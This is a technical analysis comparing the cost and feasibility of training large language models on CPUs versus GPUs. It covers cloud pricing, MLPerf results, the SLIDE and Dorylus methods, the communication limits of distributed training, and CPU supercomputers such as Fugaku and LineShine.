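Amazon's m7i.48xlarge server has 96 Intel cores with AMX and cost $9.68 an hour on demand in the United States at late-2025 list prices. Its p5.48xlarge server has eight H100 GPUs and cost $55.04. The CPU server has a peak of 226 TFLOP/s at 2.3 GHz, and the GPU server has a peak of 7,920 TFLOP/s. The GPU server is thus 35 times as fast in theory but only 5.7 times as expensive, so the same work costs 6.2 times as much on the CPU server if both reach the same utilisation.

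Other assumptions give quite different ratios:

| Assumption | CPU cost ÷ GPU cost |
|---|---|
| Same utilisation on both | 6 |
| GPU at 35%, CPU at 20% | 11 |
| GPU at 40%, CPU at 10% | 25 |
| GPU at 35% in 8-bit numbers, CPU at 20% in 16-bit | 22 |
| Same utilisation, CPU without a matrix extension | about 100 |

The second row is the most reasonable central estimate. A run of 10^21 FLOP, enough to train a model with 3 billion parameters on about 55 billion tokens, would take roughly 100 hours and cost $5,500 on the GPU server. On the CPU server, it would take 256 days and cost about $59,500. A developer could finish sooner by renting more CPU servers, and the total price would stay the same if splitting the work among them caused no loss of efficiency.

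Under the same assumptions, training a model the size of Apertus would cost $37 million on GPUs and $400 million on CPUs. The CPU figure is too low because it leaves out the losses from connecting thousands of servers, which are significant at that scale.

"Within an order of magnitude" therefore still holds at peak, and perhaps for well-tuned programs that spend nearly all their time on large 16-bit matrix multiplications. It probably does not hold for a language model trained with ordinary software. It fails clearly on CPUs without matrix extensions, and against a developer who can make good use of 8-bit numbers on the GPU. (AMX chips of this generation do multiply 8-bit integers, but training generally needs floating-point numbers.)

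Small differences between servers matter less. Amazon's version of the CPU server with half the memory cost $8.57 an hour, which reduces the ratio at peak from 6.2 to 5.5. If the CPUs could hold the 3.2 GHz that Amazon advertises for all cores, the ratio would be 4.4.

Spot prices, the discounted rates for interruptible servers, can change the ratio much more. If a developer got the CPU server at 70% off and paid full price for GPUs, the ratio at peak would drop to 1.8. This is the same uneven comparison as in 2017, when Google's interruptible CPUs looked cheaper than full-price GPUs. An equal percentage discount on both servers would leave the ratio unchanged, but a developer may face the uneven prices in practice if spot CPUs are plentiful and spot GPUs are sold out.

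### A timed comparison from MLPerf

MLPerf Training is an industry contest in which companies measure how long their hardware takes to train a set of models to a fixed quality. Intel entered CPU-only clusters in the June 2023 round. Sixteen servers, each with two AMX processors, trained BERT in 31 minutes. That entry was in the open division, which permits changes to the model and training method. One server with eight H100s took between five and six minutes in the same round, under the stricter rules of the closed division.

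The CPU cluster used about 8.3 server-hours and the GPU machine about 0.09. At the Amazon prices above, those hours would cost roughly $80 and $5, a ratio of 16. Intel's servers had somewhat more cores than Amazon's, so the true ratio is a little higher.

This is more than twice the peak ratio of 6, so Intel's engineers got well under half the GPU's utilisation, even though they presumably knew how to program their own chips. Some of the loss came from coordinating sixteen servers, which the single GPU machine did not have to do. BERT is also small by current standards, with about 340 million parameters, and a larger model might have used the matrix units better. On the other hand, Intel entered the open division, where the greater freedom may have helped its result. The result fits the middle of the range in the table, and the optimistic end is hard to believe without a similar timing to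 support it.

### Owning the servers and the shortages of 2026

Rental prices include the cloud company's margin, which may be larger on GPUs than on CPUs. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, provides a way to remove it. The hourly cost of an accelerator in this analysis has three parts:

- The purchase price times 1.5, to cover the rest of the system, spread over four years.
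- Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus 30% for cooling and other overhead.
- 25 cents for operations.

Matsuoka expresses the cost per unit of data that the memory delivers. In hourly terms, a new GB300, one of Nvidia's current accelerators, costs its owner about $2.76 at 2026 prices. Renters pay much more. Amazon's late-2025 price for the older H100 was $6.88 per GPU-hour. Matsuoka puts Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 200,000 accelerators, at about $1.25 billion a month, or at most $8.56 per accelerator-hour.

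The same method applies to CPUs. This assumes the GB300 has at least the B200's 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. A server with two Xeon 8580s draws about a kilowatt and has a peak of 283 TFLOP/s. For training on it to cost no more than ten times as much as on the GB300, at equal utilisation, the whole server would have to cost less than about $109,000, as most two-processor servers do. If the CPUs reach only half the GPU's utilisation, the limit falls to about $48,000, which a server with a lot of memory could exceed at 2026 prices.

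CPUs compare much better on cost if their owner bought them long ago for something else, as Hadjis and colleagues pointed out in 2016. The two-Xeon server then costs only about 35 cents an hour for power and operations, and it provides nearly as much peak speed per dollar as a new GB300 at full cost. This matters more for governance than any rental price, because a government or large firm cut off from accelerators may already own thousands of servers. The comparison is less favorable against a rival with old GPUs, since an H100 whose purchase cost has been recovered provides almost four times as much peak speed per dollar as the old Xeons. The advantage is also limited to servers with matrix extensions, which nearly all servers built before 2023 lack.

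Spare CPUs may be harder to find than they were. *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that AI agents, which run programs and use software tools as they work, have increased the need for CPUs alongside GPUs. An owner who trains on idle servers therefore gives up the income those servers could earn if rented out.

Memory has also become expensive. Contract prices for conventional memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Matsuoka, and continued to rise in the second. The three large suppliers moved most of their production to HBM and server products, and substantial new factory capacity is not due until 2027 and 2028. CPU servers hold hundreds of gigabytes of conventional memory, so their cost rises. But memory already makes up 40 to 50% of the cost of an accelerator's components, so it is hard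 to say whether the shortage affects the cost of CPU servers or accelerators more. A uniform 20% rise in CPU server prices would move the central estimate from 11 to 13, a small change compared with the uncertainty about utilisation.

### Whether future CPUs could close the gap

Dongarra, Matsuoka and Torsten Hoefler, another leading supercomputing researcher, argue in *Do We Still Need GPUs?* (2026) that future CPUs could do much of the work now done on GPUs. Predictions like this, such as the 2016 forecast by Hadjis and colleagues, have a poor record, but some of the obstacles are smaller now than they were in 2016.

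A CPU maker could fit enough matrix units on a chip to match the H100's 8-bit arithmetic without giving up the ordinary cores. The unit that Ye and colleagues designed does 4 trillion 8-bit operations per second and takes up 0.53 square millimetres in a manufacturing process about ten years old. Matching the H100 would take about 500 of these units, or some 260 square millimetres. A large server processor has several times that area, and a newer process would shrink the units considerably.

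Memory is the harder part. Tom's Hardware gives the LX2's peak as 240 TFLOP/s in 16-bit numbers, only 1.7 times that of the Xeon 8580, but its HBM delivers about 11 times as much data per second. By the calculation above, matrices with fewer than 200 rows can keep the LX2 busy, while the Xeon needs 1,200. A CPU of this kind would lose much less of its peak performance waiting for data, though its HBM holds only 32 gigabytes and the programmer has to move data in and out of slower memory. Its developers had to work extensively on software, scheduling and data placement before the matrix units stayed busy.

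GPUs are also improving. From the A100 to the B200, peak 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Those chips came out four years apart, so peak speed grew by more than 60% a year. Prices rose too, so the gain per dollar was smaller, but CPUs would have to improve faster than that gain to narrow the gap. *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (2020), which Matsuoka co-wrote, predicted that designs such as Tensor Cores would soon reach diminishing returns, but the sevenfold increase came after that paper.

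GPUs also use less electricity for the same amount of computation. At their rated power, an H100 gets about 1.4 TFLOP/s per watt and a B200 about 2.3, compared with 0.4 for the Xeon 8580. The LX2 may have the same disadvantage as other CPUs. Lockwood (2026), a supercomputing specialist, guesses in the conference notes *ISC'26 recap* that SME will handle small or oddly shaped matrices well but be less efficient per operation than a GPU's matrix units, and so less suited to the huge matrices of a transformer. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power is a minor part of the cost of a new machine, but it matters much more at a site whose grid connection limits how many machines can run.

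A CPU that did catch up with accelerators would probably need large matrix units and a lot of HBM. Accelerator makers are already competing for that memory, so such a chip would be more expensive and scarcer than the CPUs in ordinary data centres today. Regulators could also identify it by its performance, even if its maker called it a CPU. The CPUs already in use are the hardest to control, but most of them have no matrix extension.

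## Training methods designed for CPUs

The same matrix arithmetic costs about 100 times as much on rented CPUs without matrix extensions as on rented GPUs. Faster CPU arithmetic would narrow this gap, and so would doing less arithmetic. If a CPU could skip 99% of the operations a GPU performs, the two would cost about the same. SLIDE, a training method published by researchers at Rice University and Intel in 2019, skips more than 99% of the operations, but only for networks of an unusual shape.

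### How SLIDE chooses what to compute

For any one input, most units in a wide layer produce values near zero and barely affect the result. *Scalable and Sustainable Deep Learning via Randomized Hashing* (2016), a forerunner of SLIDE, reported that networks using only 5% of their units stayed within 1% of their original accuracy on average. The units that matter are hard to identify without first computing every unit in the layer.

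Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019), in *SLIDE*, did this with locality-sensitive hashing. A hash function turns a long list of numbers into a short code, and a locality-sensitive one tends to give similar lists the same code. A simple version treats each list as an arrow in space, draws a random plane through the origin and records which side of the plane the arrow falls on. Two arrows that point in nearly the same direction usually fall on the same side. A unit responds strongly when its weights line up with its input, so a unit whose weights share a code with the input is a good candidate. Training then goes as follows:

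1. The program hashes every unit's weights and files the unit in a set of tables under the resulting codes. The main experiment used 50 tables, each with a key made of eight codes.
2. For each training example, the program hashes the input to the layer in the same way and collects the units filed under matching keys.
3. It computes the outputs of those units and treats all the others as zero.
4. It sends the error back through the same units and changes only their weights.
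5. It refiles the units as their weights change, after 50 iterations at first and then at lengthening intervals.

A key of eight codes makes accidental matches rare, and having 50 tables gives a good candidate many chances to turn up. If a unit and an input agree on any single code with probability p, they match in at least one table with probability

1 − (1 − p⁸)⁵⁰

This is over 99.9% for p = 0.8 and about 0.3% for p = 0.3. In the experiments, the program stopped searching once it had enough units, which saved time but meant it missed some good ones.

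In the main test, Amazon-670K, the network predicts which of 670,091 products a shopper might want, given one product. It has 135,909 inputs, a single hidden layer of 128 units and one output unit per product. Only about 75 of the inputs are non-zero in a typical example, so the first layer needs about 75 × 128 = 9,600 multiplications. Computing the whole output layer would take 128 × 670,091, or about 86 million. SLIDE computed only about 3,000 output units per example, which took about 384,000 multiplications, less than 1/200 as many.

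The remaining work suits a CPU fairly well. Each example needs a different set of rows scattered across the weight matrix, so a GPU's matrix circuits have no large block to multiply. SLIDE runs each example in its own thread and lets the threads update the shared weights without waiting for one another. Two threads rarely update the same weight at once, because each updates so few of them.

### The speed tests

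Chen and colleagues trained the network with SLIDE on a server with 44 CPU cores, and in full with TensorFlow on one V100 GPU. Training converged in two hours on the CPUs and 5.5 hours on the GPU, making SLIDE 2.7 times as fast. Better use of memory and vector instructions raised that to 3.5 times. SLIDE was also more than ten times as fast as TensorFlow on the same CPUs, though far short of 200 times, because hashing and scattered memory access also take time. On a second dataset, with 205,443 possible labels, SLIDE was only 1.8 times as fast as the GPU.

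At the prices the Los Alamos team reported in 2018, 44 CPU cores would have cost about 1.4 times as much per hour as one V100. Training 3.5 times as fast on the CPU cores would therefore have cut the total cost by a factor of about 2.4.

Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs*, tuned the program with help from Intel. Their headline figure of up to seven times is relative to the older SLIDE on the same processors. Against a V100 running TensorFlow, the new version was faster by these factors:

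| Dataset | 48 CPU cores | 112 CPU cores |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon-670K (product recommendation) | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| WikiLSHTC-325K (Wikipedia categories) | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Text8 (predicting nearby words) | 9.2 | 15.5 |

Most of the improvement came from storing rows likely to be needed together next to each other in memory. Vector instructions and 16-bit numbers together contributed a factor of about 1.7. The larger server had four big processors, and at the same 2018 price per core, its saving on Amazon-670K is only about twofold, no better than in the first paper.

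### Whether the GPU had a fair test

The GPU in the 2019 test was probably idle for most of the run. One pass through the 490,449 training examples takes about 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP when the program computes every output. A V100 can do roughly 15 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, so at full speed it could have made more than 1,000 passes in the 5.5-hour run. Daghaghi and colleagues, using larger batches, got good accuracy in a few passes. Even if the 2019 run needed 50 passes, the GPU averaged about 4% of its peak speed.

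In the 2021 results, too, TensorFlow on 48 CPU cores was only 15% slower than on the V100 GPU for Amazon-670K, although the GPU had about twice the peak speed and far more memory bandwidth. The GPU's matrix circuits went almost unused because TensorFlow's automatic switch to 16-bit arithmetic converted fewer than 10% of the operations. Daghaghi and colleagues disclosed that their GPU results were out-of-the-box and that they had not tried SLIDE's algorithm on a GPU.

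In *G-SLIDE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues ran SLIDE's method on a GPU. On one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer gaming card, a pass through Amazon-670K was 11.9 times as fast as with SLIDE on a 32-core server CPU, and a pass through WikiLSHTC-325K was 20.8 times as fast. On WikiLSHTC-325K, ordinary TensorFlow on the same card was also three times as fast as SLIDE. These comparisons used the original SLIDE code. Against the tuned version, the GPU might be only around 2 times as fast on Amazon-670K and somewhere between 7 and 10 times as fast on WikiLSHTC-325K.

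Other specialised chips can also skip work in this way. *Accelerating SLIDE* (2022) reports that a reconfigurable dataflow chip, whose circuits a programmer can rearrange to follow the path of the data, ran the algorithm 7.5 times as fast as a GPU. Because skipping work is a software technique, CPUs keep the advantage only until someone writes a version for accelerators.

SLIDE was also compared with a method that requires a lot of computation. Researchers have looked for decades for ways to reduce the computation in very wide output layers, and *Adaptive Sampled Softmax with Inverted Multi-Index* (2025) describes several, including a tree structure from 2001 whose computation grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. Chen and colleagues tested one alternative, which picks classes at random, but it had to compute 20% of them to reach decent accuracy, so SLIDE easily outperformed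 it. They did not test the method in *Efficient softmax approximation for GPUs* (Grave, Joulin and colleagues, 2016), which groups words by how common they are and uses most of the computation on the common ones. However, that method depends on very uneven frequencies and might help less with products than with words.

An independent reimplementation of SLIDE had mixed results. On the smaller of the two original datasets, the Julia version described in G-Research's *Implementing SLIDE* (2022) learned faster than a full network on a V100 GPU. But that dataset was an easy test, because one label was correct for almost 40% of its test cases. On Amazon-670K, the Julia version did not reach the original's accuracy, and the full network on the GPU learned fastest. The reimplementation may be at fault, since Pan and colleagues ran the original code and got accuracy fairly close to TensorFlow's.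 Even so, the result suggests that SLIDE is hard to implement correctly.

### Graph networks and Dorylus

The case for CPUs is stronger when the data itself is sparse and too big for a GPU's memory. A graph neural network learns from items and the links between them, such as the members of a social network and their connections. In each layer, the network first gathers and combines numbers from each item's neighbours, then transforms the result with a small neural network. The gathering step does little arithmetic but fetches a lot of data from memory.

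*Dorylus* (Thorpe, Hu and colleagues, 2021) splits the two steps between two kinds of rented CPU. Ordinary servers hold the graph and do the gathering, while the matrix arithmetic runs on thousands of Amazon's serverless threads, small slices of a server that Amazon bills by the tenth of a second. Because the threads are weak and their network connections are slow, Dorylus cuts the work into small pieces and overlaps the steps. It also lets an item use slightly outdated numbers from its neighbours instead of waiting for current ones.

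For comparison, Thorpe and colleagues built versions of their system that used only CPU servers or only servers with one V100 each. These are the times and costs for a standard graph network:

| Graph | CPU servers only | Dorylus | GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-small (115 million links) | 1,005 s, $0.19 | 861 s, $0.20 | 163 s, $0.28 |
| Amazon (314 million links) | 710 s, $0.68 | 513 s, $0.79 | 385 s, $2.62 |
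| Friendster (3.6 billion links) | 1,991 s, $15.30 | 1,133 s, $13.80 | 1,490 s, $40.50 |

On Friendster, the largest graph, Dorylus was faster than the GPUs and cost about a third as much. Friendster had no meaningful labels to learn, so its training time relies on a number of passes estimated from the other graphs. Plain CPU servers cost only slightly more than Dorylus there, so the serverless threads mainly added speed. On the small, dense graph, using GPUs made training six times as fast and cost nine cents more.

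The abstract's claim that Dorylus is 4.83 times cheaper than GPUs overstates the saving. The figure matches a run of a different graph network on the Amazon graph, where Dorylus cost $2.67 and the GPUs cost $10.60, a factor of 4.0. Dorylus was also 1.22 times faster, and multiplying the two factors gives 4.83, which is its advantage in performance per dollar.

The GPUs lost on the big graphs largely because moving data between GPU memories on different machines was slow. This is less of a handicap now, because a current server with eight B200s has about 1,400 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than the 32 CPU servers in the Friendster test had combined. Training on a graph of that size might no longer require moving data between machines.

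### Why transformers gain less

SLIDE worked because more than 99% of the computation sat in one very large output layer, and nearly all of that layer was irrelevant to any given example. Transformers don't concentrate their computation in the output layer. In the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, that layer has 8,192 weights for each of 131,072 tokens, or about 1.1 billion parameters. Eliminating its computation entirely would save about 1.5% of the training compute.

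Nearly all the rest is in the hidden layers, where a program would have to keep a larger share of the units. If keeping 5% throughout were enough, as it was for the 2016 forerunner in much simpler networks, the operations would fall by a factor of 20. A CPU without a matrix extension would still cost about five times as much as a GPU that skipped nothing. On a CPU with AMX, the scattered calculations would have to use the vector instructions, which are 16 times slower at peak than the matrix unit, so nearly all of the twentyfold saving would disappear.

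Large batches make matters worse because each token needs its own 5% of the units, so a batch of thousands of tokens needs almost all of them. The CPU therefore still has to fetch nearly all the weights from memory, but does less computation with each.

Researchers have applied hashing to transformers mainly in attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. *Scatterbrain* (2021) says that most work on hashing in training offers limited understanding of when it performs well. *Sketch-GNN* (2024) summarises a successor to SLIDE that learns its hash functions during training and schedules updates to the hash tables. These changes address the overhead of hashing more than the shape of the network.

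Developers of large models skip some computation in a way that suits accelerators. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into blocks and sends each token through only a few of those blocks. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Each block is still a dense matrix, which a GPU can multiply efficiently, so the method gives CPUs no relative advantage.

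### ThirdAI and low-bit models

Two of SLIDE's inventors, Anshumali Shrivastava and Tharun Medini, founded ThirdAI in 2021 to commercialize it. The company raised $6 million that year, according to InnovationMap's *Houston artificial intelligence startup raises $6M in seed funding*. *Accelerating large-scale neural network training on CPUs with ThirdAI and AWS Graviton*, a guest post by Lakshman, Medini and Shrivastava, describes the company's later work with Amazon on training with Amazon's own Arm CPUs. In 2023 ThirdAI announced BOLT2.5B, a language model with 2.5 billion parameters trained only on CPUs. This shows that the approach can go beyond product recommendation, but Apertus is 28 times larger. *Distributed SLIDE* (2022) extended the original method to clusters of simple CPU servers with slow networks, again using sparsity to limit the work.

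Using very short numbers for a model's weights reduces the work of running the model on a CPU but barely reduces the work of training it. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a 2025 language model with about two billion parameters, limits nearly all of its weights to −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying by such a weight takes only an addition, a subtraction or nothing, so the finished model runs well on an ordinary CPU. During training, however, each step changes a weight by an amount too small for three values to record, so the program has to keep a more precise copy of every weight and calculate the changes in longer numbers.

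No large general-purpose model appears to have been trained on CPUs with hashing or low-bit methods, and BOLT2.5B may be the largest language model publicly trained this way. For now, a developer training a model like Apertus on CPUs would have to do the full dense arithmetic across a very large number of servers.

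## Training across thousands of CPU servers

One of Amazon's CPU servers with matrix units, running at 20% of its peak, would take about 4,700 years to train Apertus. Training it in 90 days would take about 19,000 of these servers, all working on the same set of weights. In practice, servers lose speed when they work together, and the loss grows with the number of servers. The estimate that CPU training costs 11 times as much as GPU training assumes no such loss.

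Supercomputers without accelerators have trained large models. The fastest, LineShine in Shenzhen, China, has sustained 1.54 exaflop/s (1.54 × 10^18 operations per second) while training a neural network. At that speed, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 75 days. But its processors and network are very different from those of a rented CPU server.

### How developers split the work

A common training recipe keeps 16 bytes in memory for each parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (the direction and size of its next change), and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 1.1 terabytes before any text goes in, which is more than the 768 gigabytes in the Amazon server.

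Developers combine several ways of dividing a model and its data among processors:

- In data parallelism, every server holds the whole model and processes a different part of the batch. After each step the servers average their gradients, so that all copies of the model stay identical.
- Sharding saves memory. The servers divide up the weights and running averages and fetch each other's portions when they need them, which increases traffic.
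- In tensor and sequence parallelism, several processors share the work on one layer or one long input. They swap intermediate results many times in every step, so they need very fast connections.
- In pipeline parallelism, each server holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. This takes little traffic, but servers sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties.
- A mixture-of-experts model adds expert parallelism, in which different servers hold different blocks and tokens travel to whichever blocks they need.

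### What the servers exchange at every step

Data parallelism is the simplest case to work out. The usual way to average gradients is an operation called all-reduce, in which the servers pass pieces of the gradient around, add them up and hand back the totals. Each server ends up sending about twice the size of the gradient, however many servers take part. With 2 bytes per number, that makes 4 bytes per parameter. The two main parts of a training step then take:

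computing time = 6 × N × b / s

exchange time = 4 × N / w

Here N is the number of parameters, b is the number of tokens each server processes per step, s is the server's speed in FLOP/s and w is its network speed in bytes per second. Computing and communicating take equal time when b = 2s / 3w, whatever the size of the model. A server with fewer tokens than this spends part of each step waiting for the network, even if it computes and communicates at the same time.

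Amazon's CPU server runs at about 45 TFLOP/s in practice and has a network connection of 50 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 6.25 gigabytes per second. It therefore needs to process at least 4,800 tokens per step for the computing to take as long as the exchange. For a model with 30 billion parameters, which fits in one server, each would then take about 19 seconds.

A developer can't keep adding tokens to a batch to give every server enough work. Beyond a certain batch size, extra examples mostly repeat what the others show, and the model learns less from each one. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists five large language-model runs, with batches of 4 million to 20 million tokens. A batch of 16 million would give about 3,300 servers 4,800 tokens each. Together, those servers would do around 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

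Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take about 28,000 servers, and each would get only 560 tokens. Each server would finish computing in about 2 seconds, then wait for an exchange that would still take 19 seconds. Utilisation would fall from 20% to a little over 2%, so the run would take more than eight times as long as planned.

GPU servers reach the same balance at nearly the same number of tokens, because Amazon gives its H100 servers much faster networking. But each GPU server is about 60 times as fast as a CPU server in practice, so a cluster of 3,400 is far more powerful. The eight GPUs in a server also exchange data over fast internal links instead of the outside network. Matching one GPU server's peak takes 35 CPU servers, each of which has to send its own full set of gradients.

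Developers can get around this limit by compressing the gradients, by splitting the model so that each server exchanges only part of them, or by letting groups of servers train separately for many steps before combining their results. The American company Prime Intellect used the last method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and used GPU servers on three continents, which combined their results only once every 100 steps. But no more than 14 servers took part at a time. With thousands of groups, each would train on little data between exchanges, and their results would be harder to combine. Hadjis and colleagues found the same trade-off with 33 CPU servers in 2016.

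Failures also become more frequent as the number of servers grows. If each server failed once every five years, a group of 28,000 would have a failure about every hour and a half. The developer would need spare servers and frequent backups of the model to avoid losing much of the training time to restarts.

### Cloud networks and supercomputer networks

A supercomputer's designers expect all its nodes (the individual servers) to work on one problem, so they spend much more on the network. Each LineShine node has eight 200 Gb/s network interfaces built into its two processor packages, as Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe. This compares with Amazon's servers as follows:

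| Server | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Network (Gb/s) | Gb/s per TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon CPU server (m7i.48xlarge) | 226 | 50 | 0.22 |
| Amazon server with eight H100s (p5.48xlarge) | 7,920 | 3,200 | 0.40 |
| LineShine node | 482 | 1,600 | 3.3 |

LineShine has 15 times as much network capacity per unit of peak speed as the Amazon CPU server. Its nodes have as much network bandwidth as those of Aurora, an American supercomputer with six GPUs per node, and twice as much as those of Frontier, according to *Towards exascale fully relativistic pseudopotential density functional theory calculations* (2026). A message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross one link in LineShine's network, while ordinary cloud connections typically take tens of microseconds from end to end.

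Even this network has less capacity per node at its upper levels. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) puts the capacity between the two halves of the machine at 3.5 million Gb/s or more. If every node in one half sent data to the other half at once, each would get about 300 Gb/s, less than a fifth of its own connection speed. That is still six times the network bandwidth of Amazon's CPU server.

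Cloud companies rent out some CPU servers with faster networks. Amazon's hpc7a, which it sells for scientific simulations, has a 300 Gb/s network. But it uses AMD processors without a matrix extension, so a developer who chose it for the network would lose most of the computing speed.

### Fugaku-LLM and the Sunway models

The best example of a complete language model trained without accelerators is Fugaku-LLM, which Japanese universities, companies and the research institute RIKEN released in May 2024. They trained it on 13,824 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer, about 9% of the machine. The model has 13 billion parameters and trained on 380 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (3.8 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

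Fugaku's processor, the A64FX, has high-bandwidth memory but no matrix extension. Each processor peaks at about 6.8 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, giving the nodes in the run a combined peak of 93 petaflop/s (93,000 TFLOP/s). At 10% utilisation, the training would have taken a little over five weeks. The group first had to adapt software written for GPUs, and reported that its changes made the matrix multiplications six times as fast and communication three times as fast.

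Without that kind of work, utilisation can be very low. Zhang and colleagues list another project that trained a small cosmology network on 16,384 A64FX processors and reached about 2% of their peak performance.

Training Fugaku-LLM took less than 1/200 as much compute as training Apertus. By the earlier estimate, about 84 of Amazon's newer CPU servers could do the arithmetic for Fugaku-LLM in 90 days for $1.8 million. Ordinary cloud networking can handle that few servers, so a well-funded company could repeat the project today without a supercomputer.

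China's Sunway machine has handled models with far more parameters. In 2022 Chinese researchers described BaGuaLu, a training system that ran on 96,000 Sunway nodes. It trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters at just over 1 exaflop/s, mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, and could hold one with 174 trillion.

These parameter counts are a poor guide to training compute. A CPU supercomputer has a lot of memory relative to its speed, so it can store a huge number of expert blocks, most of which are not used for any given token. Estimating compute with the 6ND rule would require the number of parameters active for each token and the number of tokens in a full training run. BaGuaLu's main result was the system's speed, and its developers did not release a finished model of either size. At 1 exaflop/s, Sunway would need 116 days to do 10^25 FLOP.

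It is also debatable whether Sunway counts as a CPU machine. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) puts it in that category and describes a processor with six groups of cores, each with one management core and 64 compute cores in an eight-by-eight grid. The paper also counts Tianhe-3 as CPU-based, although each of its processors has 1,536 accelerator cores and only 16 general-purpose ones. Both designs put the accelerator on the same chip as the CPU, so they are very different from a cloud company's Intel or AMD servers.

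### LineShine and its processor

LineShine has led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, since June 2026. The ranking uses a test called Linpack, which solves a huge system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its score as 2.198 exaflop/s, against 1.809 for El Capitan, the American machine that previously ranked first. LineShine drew 42.2 megawatts. The top ten was the same in the November list (TOP500, 2026).

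The machine has 22,680 nodes, each with two LX2 processors. An LX2 has 304 Arm cores, and each core has an SME matrix unit that can do 512 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers. At 1.55 billion cycles per second, each processor peaks at 304 × 512 × 1.55 × 10^9 FLOP/s, or 241 TFLOP/s. The whole machine peaks at about 11 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

An LX2 core does half as many operations per cycle as an Intel core with AMX, but the LX2 has five times as many cores as the Xeon 8580. Most of the LX2's speed comes from its matrix units. Their theoretical peak is about four times that of the chip's ordinary vector instructions, according to *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026). Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) describes them as AI acceleration units embedded in the processor.

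The LX2 is a poor guide to what an organisation could do with the CPUs it already owns or can rent cheaply, because it has high-bandwidth memory, which ordinary server CPUs lack, and uses 690 watts, roughly twice as much as the Xeon. The builders have not disclosed who manufactures the chip or what it costs.

LineShine's lead in 64-bit arithmetic overstates its strength in AI. TOP500 also publishes results for a mixed-precision test, which does most of its arithmetic with shorter numbers and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. LineShine came fourth on that test, with 7.92 exaflop/s against El Capitan's 16.7. The LX2 is four times as fast in 16-bit as in 64-bit arithmetic, but AI accelerators usually speed up by much more when they use shorter numbers. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU only supercomputer* calls LineShine a champion in 64-bit arithmetic but "not a world-leading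 AI training machine".

7.92 exaflop/s is 72% of LineShine's 16-bit peak. The matrix units can run close to full speed on a long series of large multiplications. Sustaining that speed is harder when training a model, because the program keeps switching between multiplications, smaller operations and communication.

### Training a satellite-image model on LineShine

Zhang and colleagues measured the 1.54 exaflop/s with a transformer of 6.3 billion parameters that reconstructs satellite images from heavily compressed data. They used 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) on 20,480 nodes. Those nodes have a theoretical peak of 9.83 exaflop/s, so utilisation was 15.7%. Excluding time spent on communication and data loading, the speed was 2.16 exaflop/s.

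The way they divided the model follows the layout of the chip. An LX2 has eight clusters of 38 cores, and each cluster has its own 4 gigabytes of fast memory and 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The training program runs one process per cluster:

1. Four neighbouring clusters share the work on each sequence and pass data through their common memory.
2. Groups of four nodes divide up the optimiser's records, which would take too much memory if every process kept a full set.
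3. Across the rest of the machine, the program uses data parallelism and averages the gradients over the network.

In tests on 128 nodes, increasing the group of clusters that share a sequence from four to eight more than doubled the time per step. Four clusters fit on one half of the processor, but eight have to communicate between the halves. A cluster can read its own fast memory at 450 gigabytes per second, but memory on the other half of the chip at only 170 and memory on the neighbouring processor at only 45.

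Most of the performance came from software. On a single node, a training step took 51.3 seconds with the chip vendor's standard mathematical library. Better placement of data in fast memory cut this to 26.3 seconds, and new code for the matrix and vector units cut it to 7.7. Faster communication and a redesigned runtime cut it to 5.0 seconds, about a tenth of the original time. An organisation without engineers capable of this work might get only a small part of the machine's potential performance.

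Going from one node to 20,480 reduced each node's speed by 24%. A single node must therefore have reached about 21% of its peak, close to the 20% assumed earlier for a well-programmed Intel server. The loss would have been larger with a normal batch size. Zhang and colleagues increased the batch size as they added nodes, up to 252 million tokens, which is at least 12 times as many as in the language-model runs they list. Each node therefore had more than 12,000 tokens per step. A language model trained with a batch of 16 million tokens would have fewer than 800 per node, or about 50 per cluster. The LX2's matrix units need matrices with roughly 200 rows to run efficiently, so the developer would have to divide the layers differently and accept more traffic.

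Zhang and colleagues argue that the giant batch improved training. Starting from the same partly trained model, the full machine reached an error level in 50 steps that four nodes had not reached after more than 5,000. But the full machine processed around 12.6 billion tokens in its 50 steps, while four nodes would have processed only about 250 million in 5,000, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of more data.

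The tests were also short. Each ran for 20 steps and averaged the last ten, which took about a minute at full scale. A 75-day run would have to handle failed nodes, backups and changes to the data. If each node failed once every five years, the full machine would have a failure roughly every two hours.

### The same model on CPUs and on accelerators

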